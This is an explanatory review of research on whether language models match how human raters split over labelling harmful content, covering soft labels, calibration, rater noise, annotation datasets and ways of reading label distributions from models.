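# Do language models reproduce how people disagree about harmful content?

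## What it means for a model to match a divided crowd

Research on harmful content depends on labels from people. A company or research group shows each post to several raters, often crowd workers on an online marketplace, and asks whether it is toxic, hateful, offensive or unsafe. The raters often disagree. Researchers usually keep the majority answer and discard the other votes, assuming that every post has one correct label and that a majority vote identifies it. A growing number of researchers reject that assumption and treat the disagreement as information about the post. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, now do part of the labelling. A model can assign a probability to each possible label, which raises the question of whether those probabilities are split in the same proportions as the raters' votes on each post.

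Split votes are common enough to matter. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five votes on each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. All five raters agreed on a little over 40% of the tweets, while 29% split them four to one and 28% split them three to two. Split votes are probably less common in ordinary tweets, because the team deliberately picked many tweets on which automatic classifiers had disagreed. Carelessness is unlikely to explain much of the division, because the team mixed in test tweets with known answers and removed every rater who got fewer than 70% of them right.

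### One post, five raters and four models

In an invented example, five raters read the post "Whoever designed this car park needs to go back to primary school." Three call it offensive and two do not.

The *vote share* of a label is the fraction of an item's raters who chose it, here 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive". The full set of vote shares is the post's *soft label*. The *majority label* is the answer that most raters chose, here "offensive". Storing only the majority label makes this post indistinguishable from one that all five raters called offensive. Soft labels also work with more than two answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which teams predict soft labels. In one of its examples, four raters judged how sarcastic a reply was on a scale from 1 to 6, and answered 1, 3, 1 and 2. The soft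 label puts 0.5 on the answer 1 and 0.25 each on 2 and 3.

*Spread* is how divided the raters, or a model's probabilities, are between the labels on one item. With two labels, a common measure is p(1−p), where p is the vote share of either label. It is 0 when everyone agrees and at most 0.25, at an even split; for the car-park post it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A *contested item* is one on which about a third or more of the raters reject the majority label, so the car-park post qualifies but a post with a four-to-one vote does not. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same threshold but also requires at least two dissenters, since a lone dissenter may have made a mistake.

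Suppose now that four models each divide their probability between the two labels for this post.

| Model's output (offensive / not offensive) | Majority label | Spread (raters: 0.24) | Distance from the raters' 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | right | 0 | 40 points |
| 60 / 40 | right | 0.24 | 0 points |
| 40 / 60 | wrong | 0.24 | 20 points |
| 50 / 50 | tie | 0.25 | 10 points |

Accuracy on the majority label, the usual test of a classifier, does not distinguish the 100/0 output from the 60/40 output. Both count as right because they favor "offensive", but the 100/0 output leaves out the 40% of raters who saw nothing wrong with the post. The 40/60 output has exactly the raters' spread but puts the majority on the wrong side. Ni and colleagues give the same warning using vote shares of 0.2 and 0.8, which have identical variance but opposite majorities. A 50/50 output comes very close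 to the right spread but favors neither label. Only the 60/40 output matches the raters on both the majority label and the amount of disagreement.

By plain distance, the 40/60 output is closer to the raters' split than the 100/0 output, although it gets the majority label wrong. Whether that ranking makes sense depends on how the output will be used. A moderator who must delete the post or leave it up needs the right label, but an editor looking for posts that deserve a second look will learn more from the 40/60 output.

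A match on one post is weak evidence that a model matches the crowd. A model that gave 60/40 to every post would match the car-park post by luck and be far off on a post that all five raters found harmless. To match a crowd, a model's probabilities have to track the vote shares from post to post. Five votes are also only a rough estimate of how a larger crowd would divide.

The outputs may also depend on how developers trained the model. A *base model* is trained only to predict text, by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of a passage. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give the answers that people prefer. Two models built on the same base can therefore assign different probabilities to the possible answers about the same post. To isolate the effect of later training, researchers compare models that share a base, as Ni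 and colleagues do in their tests of reasoning.

### Why judgments of harm divide people

Part of the division comes from the post itself. The wording of the car-park post supports two readings, so one rater may take it as a joke about bad planning and another as an insult to a real architect. The three-to-two tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues inspected by hand included many rhetorical questions, outbursts of anger with no clear target ("Amen! Enough of this crap!") and pronouns that referred to earlier tweets the raters never saw. Raters guess differently at what such tweets mean. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, point out that a harsh comment looks milder to someone who imagines it as a reply to abuse, and that raters disagree about posts that quote abuse in order to criticise it. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You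 Do It Right?*, assigned a main cause to each of 1,518 three-to-two splits in the same collection of tweets, attributing 302 to ambiguous wording and 218 to missing information.

A trained linguist attributed the disagreement over 996 of the tweets, about two thirds, to the raters' own sensitivities and beliefs, and over only 2 to carelessness. A second linguist agreed only moderately with these judgments, and the disagreement over about 40% of the tweets seemed to have more than one cause. Still, independent work also suggests that people draw the line in different places. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) fitted a statistical model to labels from 11,143 raters, giving each comment a score for how hateful it is and each rater a separate score for severity. In this model, two raters can agree about which of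 two comments is worse and still label one of them differently because their thresholds differ. Background also matters. The literature review in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) includes a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments to be more toxic than a control group did. But group membership is a poor guide to any one person's vote. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more strongly than geography or culture does.

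### Why calibration is a different test

Researchers have long checked classifiers for *calibration*, meaning whether stated confidence equals the chance of being correct. If a model makes 100 predictions with a probability of 0.9, about 90 of them should be right. Calibration is easy to confuse with matching a crowd, because both tests use the same number. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, collect explanations of calibration from earlier papers and find wording that fits either meaning. A probability of 0.6 on "offensive" may mean a 60% chance that "offensive" is correct, or that 60% of people would choose it.

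Suppose 100 posts like the one about the car park each get a three-to-two vote for "offensive", and the majority label counts as the correct answer. A model that puts 100% on "offensive" every time is always right, so its calibration is perfect, even though it gives no weight to the 40% who dissent on each post. A model that puts 60% on "offensive" every time matches the crowd exactly, but a calibration test gives it an error of 40 points because it is always right with only 60% confidence.

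*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows on real votes that calibration error can be worse for a predictor that matches the raters exactly than for one that doesn't. The paper uses pairs of sentences, each with 100 votes on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. An ideal predictor that outputs the recorded vote shares always picks the majority label and has zero distance from the raters. Yet its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, was 0.25. RoBERTa, a trained classifier, had a lower error of 0.14, though it picked the majority label only 74% of the time. The paper then applies temperature scaling, a standard remedy for overconfident classifiers, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to flatten or sharpen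 its probabilities. This reduced RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The same arithmetic applies to harmful posts when raters' votes are split.

Calibrating a model more closely to the majority label can make it match the crowd less well. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset in which one group of items had a true split of 70/30. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error against the majority label from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against labels drawn at random from the true split rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label in the divided group was always the same, so pushing confidence past 70% and towards certainty reduced the error against that label. The researchers designed this example to show the effect, but they found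 the same tendency with real human votes on small photographs, where matching the vote shares required much flatter probabilities than matching the majority labels did.

One possible fix is to check a model's confidence against the answer of a randomly chosen rater, as Tao and colleagues do. On the car-park post, 60% confidence would then be exactly right. The two tests would still differ, though by less, because calibration is an average over many predictions. Suppose a model answers "offensive" with 60% confidence on two posts, when 80% of raters call the first offensive and only 40% the second. Its confidence is correct on average but 20 points off on each post.

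*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) applies calibration to the vote itself. When 60 of 100 raters choose an answer, that answer should be correct on 60% of such questions. This makes sense for a quiz with an answer key, but it is hard to say who would write the key for the car-park post. Zhang and colleagues argue that toxicity may have no correct label apart from the readers' judgments.

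A model can still be uncertain about its own answer. A 50/50 output could mean that people are evenly divided or that the prediction should not be trusted, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone. Baan and colleagues (2024) conclude that one distribution cannot represent both. They would use the label probabilities to represent how people divide and estimate the risk of error separately.

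### Where the question arises

Language models now do several jobs that human raters used to do. Ni and colleagues list classifying text, choosing between chatbot answers and judging the output of other models, which in practice includes judging whether an answer is safe. Some of these labels are used to train further models, so any disagreement lost in labelling is also missing from the models trained on them. Ni and colleagues also suggest a more direct use, in which a system passes cases where people are likely to disagree to a person. A model that always puts 100% on one label can't help identify those cases.

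Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years to enforce the content rules on its apps. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. In November, Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company needs one correct answer for each post to count mistakes, and the count is little help in judging how the systems handle posts on which its own reviewers would have split.

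Some labelling projects ask raters for their own view, while others ask them to apply a single standard, a distinction Baan and colleagues take from earlier work. Vote shares are the right target for a model when the question is how people would take a post. But a platform might only want to enforce its rules, which calls for a single standard. A three-to-two vote then means that some raters misread the rule or that the rule is unclear, and a model has no reason to reproduce the split.

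## How the human target is built from votes, and how much of it is noise

To predict how people would take a post, a model has to match the share of a larger population who would choose each label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) defines this share as the probability that a randomly drawn rater from a stated population gives the label under a stated guideline and context. The target therefore depends on the population, guideline and context. Researchers cannot observe the share directly, so they estimate it from the few raters who voted, usually by taking the raw vote share.

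### How far five votes can miss

Suppose that exactly half of a large population would call the car-park post offensive, and that a model outputs 50/50. No model could do better, but this one will never match the recorded vote, because five raters cannot divide evenly. They split three to two with probability 62.5%, which puts the observed share 0.1 away from the truth. They split four to one with probability 31.25% (0.3 away) and agree unanimously with probability 6.25% (0.5 away). The average miss is

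0.625 × 0.1 + 0.3125 × 0.3 + 0.0625 × 0.5 = 0.1875.

This figure, about 0.19, is the *noise floor*, the error that even a perfect predictor shows because only a few raters voted. The vote share of a second panel of five raters from the same population would differ from the first panel's by more than this, 0.25 on average, because chance affects both panels.

Adding raters lowers the noise floor slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many raters. With n raters and a true share p, the standard deviation of the observed share is √(p(1−p)/n). In large panels, the average error, meaning the average distance between the observed and true shares, is about 0.8 times that. For 100 raters and an even split, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the average error is 0.04. For a given number of raters, the floor is lower on posts with lopsided splits. With five raters and a true split of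 80/20, it is 0.13.

Small panels also put posts in the wrong category. If 60% of the population finds a post offensive, a panel of five will vote that it is not offensive 32% of the time. If 80% find it offensive, the panel will still split three to two, in either direction, 26% of the time, and the post will count as contested.

Spread has a further problem, because small panels understate it on average. The observed share, written p̂, is right on average, but random variation inflates its square, which averages p² + p(1−p)/n. The observed spread p̂(1−p̂) is p̂ minus that square, so its average is

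p − p² − p(1−p)/n = p(1−p) × (n−1)/n.

With five raters, the observed spread is therefore only four fifths of the true spread on average. With three raters it is two thirds, and with 100 it is 99%. For n raters, multiplying the observed spread by n/(n−1) corrects the average over many posts but does little to improve the estimate for a single post. A three-to-two vote has an observed spread of 0.24, which the correction raises to 0.30, even though the true spread cannot exceed 0.25. A unanimous vote still has a spread of 0 after the correction, however divided the population is.

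The same formula gives a noise floor for a whole dataset. For MD-Agreement, the dataset of tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, the vote counts listed in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) give an average observed spread of 0.115, which corresponds to a true spread of about 0.144. Dividing the true spread by five, the number of raters, gives the expected squared error of a recorded vote share, about 0.029. A perfect predictor would have that mean squared error on MD-Agreement if the raters behaved like independent random draws.

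How many raters are enough depends on how the labels will be used. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) takes items with 100 votes each, randomly samples as few as three votes per item, and trains models on the resulting soft labels. According to the literature review in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the point at which extra votes stop helping can differ between learning to match a distribution and learning to rank items by uncertainty.

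### Weighting raters by reliability

Some researchers replace the raw share with the output of a statistical model. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) uses two such models on 1,200 German TikTok comments, which raters had judged for hostility to immigrants. Most comments had three raters, and the rest had up to six.

Their simpler method, the Beta-Binomial, adds one imaginary vote for each label before computing the share. Three votes out of five become 4/7, or 0.57, and three out of three become 0.8. This keeps a unanimous vote by a tiny panel from being treated as certainty, but it also pulls every estimate towards an even split, including those for comments that nobody would dispute.

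The other method, *Dawid-Skene*, dates from 1979 and weights raters by estimated reliability. It assumes that each item has one true label and that each rater has fixed error rates. It starts with a guess at every item's label, such as the majority vote, then estimates how often each rater says "hostile" when the guessed label is "hostile" and when it is not. It uses those rates to recompute the probability of each label for every item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Hakimi and colleagues needed about 50 rounds.

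Dawid-Skene measures confidence that one label is correct, and that confidence approaches certainty as votes accumulate, even if 40% of people keep disagreeing. Suppose every rater is right 80% of the time and both labels are equally common. Each "offensive" vote then multiplies the odds of "offensive" by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each opposing vote divides them by 4. With three "offensive" votes out of five, the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. With 60 out of 100, the same share, the odds are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one.

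The scores in the TikTok study fit this account. One classifier, trained on 3,800 human labels, was evaluated on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both labels equally. It scored 0.726 against the majority labels, 0.714 against the Dawid-Skene probabilities, and 0.600 against the Beta-Binomial shares. Part of the drop to 0.600 comes from the imaginary votes, which keep even a unanimous panel of three from counting as certain.

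Reliability weighting can also give strict raters less weight. If a rater calls nearly every comment offensive, Dawid-Skene estimates that this rater's "offensive" votes carry little information and discounts them. That is sensible if the comments have true labels. But if the rater has a lower threshold than most people, the method discounts a view that belongs in the crowd's split. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) writes the underlying assumption as an equation in which each recorded label is the item's true value plus an error. The paper adds that these errors are often structured, varying with the item, the rater and the rater's circumstances. The raw share, used with its noise floor, is the better target for testing whether a model matches a divided crowd. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also uses the raw share as its target, and distinguishes matching an observed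 distribution from recovering a hidden true label.

### The main datasets

Most of the votes used in this research come from a few datasets, which differ widely in the number of raters and the question raters answered. The table's last column gives the average error a perfect predictor would still make on an evenly split item, treating each judgment as a choice between two labels.

| Dataset | Items | Raters per item | What the raters judged | Average miss at an even split |
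|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement | 10,753 tweets | 5 | offensive or not | 0.19 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 27,665 posts | at least 3 | hateful rhetoric | up to 0.25 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,461 posts | about 6 | several aspects of hate speech, on five-point scales | 0.16 |
| Cross-cultural offensiveness data | 4,554 comments | about 32 | offensiveness, on a five-point scale | 0.07 |
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 60–70 | 24 safety questions | 0.05 |
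| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 16 safety questions | 0.04 |

The MD-Agreement raters, all native speakers from the US, were told to judge each tweet "independently from your opinion", and to judge the election tweets independently from their political orientation. They also received a definition of offensive language, which covered rude, violent or vulgar wording used to insult a person or group, and sarcasm meant to hurt. They disagreed despite this attempt to hold everyone to one standard. How often they split also depends on how the team chose the tweets. The team's five automatic classifiers all agreed on about 92% of the original pool, but only about a third of the tweets sent to raters came from that group. Raters split three to two on 8% of the tweets that all five classifiers had called harmless, and on 33% of those that all five had called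 offensive.

The Gab Hate Corpus takes its posts from the social network Gab and uses trained annotators. Measuring Hate Speech comes from the same project as the rater-severity model of Kennedy and colleagues. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report in *The Ghost Annotator* that raters in Measuring Hate Speech were unanimous about how violent a post was 36% of the time. In the cross-cultural data, raters were unanimous on 0.5% of comments. This gap is weak evidence about which posts are more divisive, because larger groups of raters are less likely to be unanimous. If 95% of a population would give the same answer, five raters will all give that answer 77% of the time, but 32 raters will do so only 19% of the time.

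Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) collected the cross-cultural data for *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* from 4,309 people in 21 countries, and *D3CODE* (2024) documents the dataset. Each person rated English-language comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half saw a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own idea of it. Differences between world regions were smaller among people who saw the definition, but they did not disappear.

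Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had raters judge the last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In DICES-990, raters in India and the US each judged some of the conversations. In DICES-350, the same US raters judged all 350, so if they happened to be unusually strict or lenient, the ratings would shift in the same direction for every conversation, and averaging over conversations would not remove the bias.

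A DICES rater's overall vote is "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of the questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or company policy, and "safe" only if every answer was no. Under this rule, occasional mistakes on single questions add up. A rater who wrongly answered yes 2% of the time, independently on each of 16 questions, would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

The wording of a question can also change how raters vote. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that raters judging an image and its prompt gave very different answers about harm to themselves and harm to other people. If a model and the raters are asked differently worded questions, the model may fail to match the raters' vote shares for that reason alone.

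### Real differences or careless answers

Larger panels reduce sampling error but not the error caused by careless raters. If a tenth of raters answer by flipping a coin, a post on which everyone else agrees will get a split of about 95/5, however many people vote. A model that correctly predicted unanimity among the other raters would then look overconfident.

Leonardelli and colleagues tested whether their split votes were random by training classifiers on them. A classifier trained on the majority labels of 900 three-to-two tweets scored 0.639, against 0.746 for one trained on 900 unanimous tweets. The first classifier would have learned nothing from random labels, so the majority in a close vote carries information. The test is weaker evidence about the two dissenters, because raters who made occasional mistakes about a single true label would produce the same result. Lu and colleagues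 go further and attribute the splits to the tweets' inherent ambiguity, citing Sandri and colleagues, even though that study traced most of the splits to the raters themselves.

The cross-cultural data give better evidence of lasting differences between people. In the analysis by Davani and colleagues, differences between individual raters accounted for 39.5% of the variance in scores, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Each person scored dozens of comments, so occasional mistakes would mostly average out, leaving a steady tendency to score high or low. Some of that tendency may come from how people use the scale, since one person's 2 may express the same reaction as another's 3. The participants also answered a questionnaire about their moral concerns. Those who scored one point above their country's average on care for others' suffering rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, a small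 effect on a five-point scale.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines which words raters relied on when they disagreed. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three raters each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, marking the words that justified their choice. The analysis covers posts on which raters disagreed only about whether the content was hateful or merely offensive, which made up 42.6% of all disputed posts in the test set. For each pair of raters, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number either had marked. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap of at least one half, and a noticeable group marked exactly the same words.

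Raters who had misread a post would probably have marked different words, so the result counts against misreading as the main cause. It does not rule out carelessness, because a hateful post often contains one conspicuous slur that an inattentive rater would mark too. The marked words overlapped slightly more between pairs who chose different labels than between pairs who chose the same label (0.586 against 0.568), a difference well within chance. As further evidence, Muhumuza and colleagues note that disagreement was most common on posts with an "offensive" majority, at 68%, against 51% for hate speech and 36% for normal posts. But "offensive" is the middle category, so random error could produce a similar peak. The researchers acknowledge that with three raters, a two-to-one vote may come from one person misreading the post.

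The most direct evidence of noise comes from asking the same people twice. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 ratings on each of 990 chatbot conversations and repeated the exercise four months later. Nineteen raters took part both times. Eleven contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. The paper doesn't report how many answers were repeated, so these counts can't be converted to error rates, but some raters were clearly much less consistent than others. On about a quarter of the conversations, each side had between 15 and 25 of the 40 votes. Sampling error could not produce a split that close if 90% of the crowd agreed, but inconsistent raters could account for part of it.

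The TikTok study found a third source of disagreement, the design of the task. In a pilot, raters answered one broad question about hostility to immigrants and barely agreed, scoring 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then split the question in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, though on a slightly different measure. Some of the original disagreement evidently came from raters combining the two judgments in different ways.

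An expert who labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the votes agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual raters more than the raters agreed with each other (0.65 against 0.47). This would happen if raters scattered around a shared standard, in which case some of their dissent would be error. It would also happen if the expert's views were close to the middle of the group's.

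The evidence supports treating near-even splits in large panels as mostly real disagreement, since many raters would have to be careless to produce them. A lone dissenter among three or five raters is much harder to interpret. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES-350 raters for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, but they still list separating sincere disagreement from error as unfinished work.

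### When an expert label exists

Even a perfectly measured split in human votes may be the wrong target for a platform that only wants to enforce its rules. DICES-350 allows a direct test of this, because a trust and safety expert labelled every conversation and five more experts checked each label.

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) found that the crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the crowd said safe and the expert said unsafe, and in 4% it was the reverse. The 34% depends on the sample, because the experts had labelled half the conversations unsafe. The crowd's majority called 60% of that half safe and 8% of the other half unsafe. The crowd was more lenient than the experts even though a single yes to any question made a rater's vote "unsafe".

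Some of the mismatches support the objection. In one conversation, a user describes plans to set off fireworks on the Fourth of July and the chatbot cheerfully joins in. The expert marked the conversation unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, a reason few raters would think of without knowing the company's policy. The crowd and the experts also agreed least about breaches of company guidelines, where the correlation between their answers was 0.39, compared with 0.66 for harmful content and 0.70 for political content.

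Labels from trained policy raters also seem reliable when checked. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) treats these labels as ground truth. To test that assumption, researchers relabelled 500 comments using the public policy text. They disputed at most 2% of the labels on comments that policy raters had marked as violations, and 8% of the labels on comments marked as non-violations. The researchers may have been wrong in some of these cases, since they were not trained as policy raters and could not see the surrounding conversation.

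Wang and colleagues reply that experts know the policy and its history, while a varied crowd knows how a remark comes across to the people it concerns. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers "Great!" The expert label was unsafe, and 71% of Black raters agreed, compared with 44% of White raters. The gap is only suggestive, because each group had about two dozen people and this conversation was picked out of 350. Still, neither the expert label nor the crowd's overall vote share would have revealed it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) decline to call either side's labels correct in a shorter version of the work, *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*.

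The reply is convincing for a remark that insults a group, but much less so for the fireworks. When people are asked about a company policy they haven't seen, the split in their answers mostly measures how many of them guessed the policy correctly. DICES combines both kinds of question into a single overall vote, so a model's distance from that vote is hard to interpret without the separate answers.

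Raters also disagree when they apply a written rule. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten raters per item read a specific rule and decided whether the item broke it. Their individual answers matched the benchmark's label 81.6% of the time. A language model had generated the labels, so some of the mismatches may be its errors, and the benchmark's designers had deliberately made many of the chatbot responses borderline. A platform that wants its rules enforced could collect several votes per post from trained policy raters. Their vote shares would show where the rule itself is unclear, which neither an untrained crowd nor a single expert label can do.

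## How a label distribution is obtained from a model

To compare a language model's output with the raters' votes, researchers need a percentage for each label. They get these percentages in three main ways. They read the probabilities that the model assigns internally to each label, ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, or ask it what share of a group of people would choose each label. The three methods can give very different distributions for the same model and post.

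### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To get *token probabilities* for a set of labels, a researcher writes a prompt that stops exactly where the label should come:

> Post: "Whoever designed this car park needs to go back to primary school." Is this post offensive, Yes or No? Answer:

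Suppose the model assigns a probability of 54% to "Yes", 36% to "No" and the remaining 10% to other tokens. The researcher drops the other tokens and rescales the two labels' probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives 60% "Yes" and 40% "No".

Reading a distribution from token probabilities works best when every label is a single token. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets to test how well models predict the answers of groups of people. They gave each answer option its own letter so that it would be a single token. They also checked that base models choose among these letters, and even a very small model put as much as 98% of its probability on them. Longer labels are harder. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a single distribution over 300 airport codes takes 300 to 900 separate runs of the model. Many companies also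 reveal only the few most probable tokens, though that is rarely a problem with two labels.

A token probability is the chance that the model will write a given label next. For a base model, which learned to predict human-written text, this probability could plausibly resemble the share of people who would give that answer. An instruction-tuned model has learned to give preferred answers, so a probability of 98% on "Yes" may only mean that the model nearly always answers "Yes".

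### Sampling and temperature

The second method needs only the model's written answers. The researcher sends the same prompt repeatedly, often ten times, and counts the replies:

> Which label would raters most likely give this post, "offensive" or "not offensive"? Reply with the label only.

If seven of the ten replies are "offensive", the *sampled distribution* is 70/30. The replies can differ because the model normally draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, each reply can also follow a different line of reasoning.

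The *temperature* setting controls how random the draws are. As in temperature scaling, the software divides every raw score by a constant, the temperature T. With two labels, this raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. A 60/40 distribution has odds of 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is 69/31. At a temperature of 2, they become √1.5, or about 1.22 to 1, which is 55/45. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of drawing the most probable label approaches 1.

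| Probability of "offensive" at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0.7 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 64% | 55% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | 75% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 91% |

Changing the temperature adds no information about how raters disagree. Suppose a model gives "offensive" a probability of 99% for two posts, one that every rater finds offensive and one that only 60% do. A temperature of about 11 would lower the probability to 60% for both posts, which is correct only for the second. With two labels, using a single temperature for all posts never changes which label is more probable for a post, or how the posts rank by predicted disagreement. It can still reduce the average error of a model that is overconfident on every post.

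*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes temperature sampling and human disagreement as distinct phenomena, and uses sampling only to approximate the model's own distribution. It takes ten samples at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1, and reports results for each temperature and for all four pooled. The pooled results are skewed towards the model's most likely answer, because the ten samples at temperature 0 will nearly always be identical.

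Sampling can also miss a split that the same model would report if prompted for the distribution. If a model predicts that raters will divide 60/40 over the car-park post, it should answer "offensive" every time it is prompted for the most likely label. All ten replies would be correct, but the sampled distribution would be 100/0. Repeated sampling would give 60/40 only if the model were prompted for the answer of one randomly chosen rater and varied its replies in that proportion.

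Small samples of replies are noisy, just as small panels of raters are, and ten replies can measure a label's share only in steps of 0.1. If a model gives "offensive" a probability of 60%, ten draws at a temperature of 1 will produce exactly six "offensive" replies only 25% of the time, and the sampled share will differ from 0.6 by 0.12 on average. A label with a probability of 3% will be missing from 74% of such samples.

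The common practice of using a low temperature removes much of whatever spread would otherwise remain in a model's replies. According to *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators* (2024), several studies that used models for labelling set the temperature to 0 or recommended low values, because the answers became more consistent without losing accuracy. This is reasonable when the goal is one label per post.

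### Asking for percentages

The third method puts the question about the crowd directly to the model:

> Suppose 100 people read this post. How many of them would call it offensive? Reply with a number only.

The reply, say "60", is a *verbalized distribution*. One request is enough, and the model can express a split without having to behave randomly.

The wording of the prompt determines what a model's stated probability means. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models for the probability of each category without mentioning raters, so a model could reasonably answer with its confidence in its own label instead of a vote share. The stated probabilities still carried some information about the votes. On 2,235 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, Wang and Li measured the divergence between each model's probabilities and the human vote shares, where 0 means the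 distributions are identical. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.178 with its full probabilities and 0.232 with only its top label. The difference was less than half as large for GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 0.268 with its full probabilities and 0.293 with only its top label.

Verbalized numbers are also coarse because models repeat a limited set of values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes reading the token probabilities of the digits themselves. If a model writes "60" but the first digit had a 60% chance of being 6 and a 40% chance of being 7, the weighted answer is 64. In tests, confidence scores calculated this way separated right labels from wrong ones about as well as scores averaged over repeated requests. The method cost 1.7 times as much as asking for a plain label, while repeated requests cost 6.8 times as much.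 The same calculation should work for vote shares, though the tests covered only confidence.

### Which method comes closest to people

Ni and colleagues compared verbalized and sampled distributions in 120 matched settings. The settings combined four model sizes, three ways of using or omitting reasoning, five labelling tasks, and prompts with and without worked examples. One task was hate speech in posts from Gab, three concerned emotions in text, and one asked which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. Only the hate speech task, which accounted for 24 of the 120 settings, involved harmful content. Each sampled distribution came from ten replies at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7.

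The results were scored in three ways. *Variance correlation* measures whether the model's output is more divided on posts that divide the raters more. *Distance* is the gap between the model's share and the raters' share. *F1* measures how well the model predicts the majority label, penalizing both false alarms and missed cases.

| Measure | Settings in which the verbalized method won |
|---|---|
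| Variance correlation, random items | 95.0% |
| Distance, random items | 92.5% |
| Distance, contested items | 98.3% |
| F1 on the majority label, random items | 28.3% |

The prompts explain part of this pattern. For the verbalized method, Ni and colleagues asked what percentage of raters would choose a label, but for sampling they asked how the majority would vote. F1 measures how well a model predicts the majority vote, so the sampling prompt suited F1, but samples from a model that followed the prompt well would not show how raters split.

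Any method that produces less extreme numbers has a large advantage on contested items, so the result for these items is less impressive than it looks. Between a third and a half of the raters reject the majority label, so a model that gives ten identical replies misses by at least 0.33, while answering 50/50 every time would miss by at most 0.17. On contested Gab posts, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without reasoning or examples missed by 0.478 with sampling and by 0.262 with verbalized percentages. Both errors are larger than a constant 50/50 answer would produce. The result for variance correlation is better evidence that the percentages contain information, because a model can't score well on it by giving the same cautious answer to every post.

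Other experiments had models simulate an answer instead of predicting the majority's. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) began with an imaginary biased coin. They told the model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model had all the information it needed, but its token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds. The results were much closer when they asked the model to state the distribution or write out a sequence of 30 flips.

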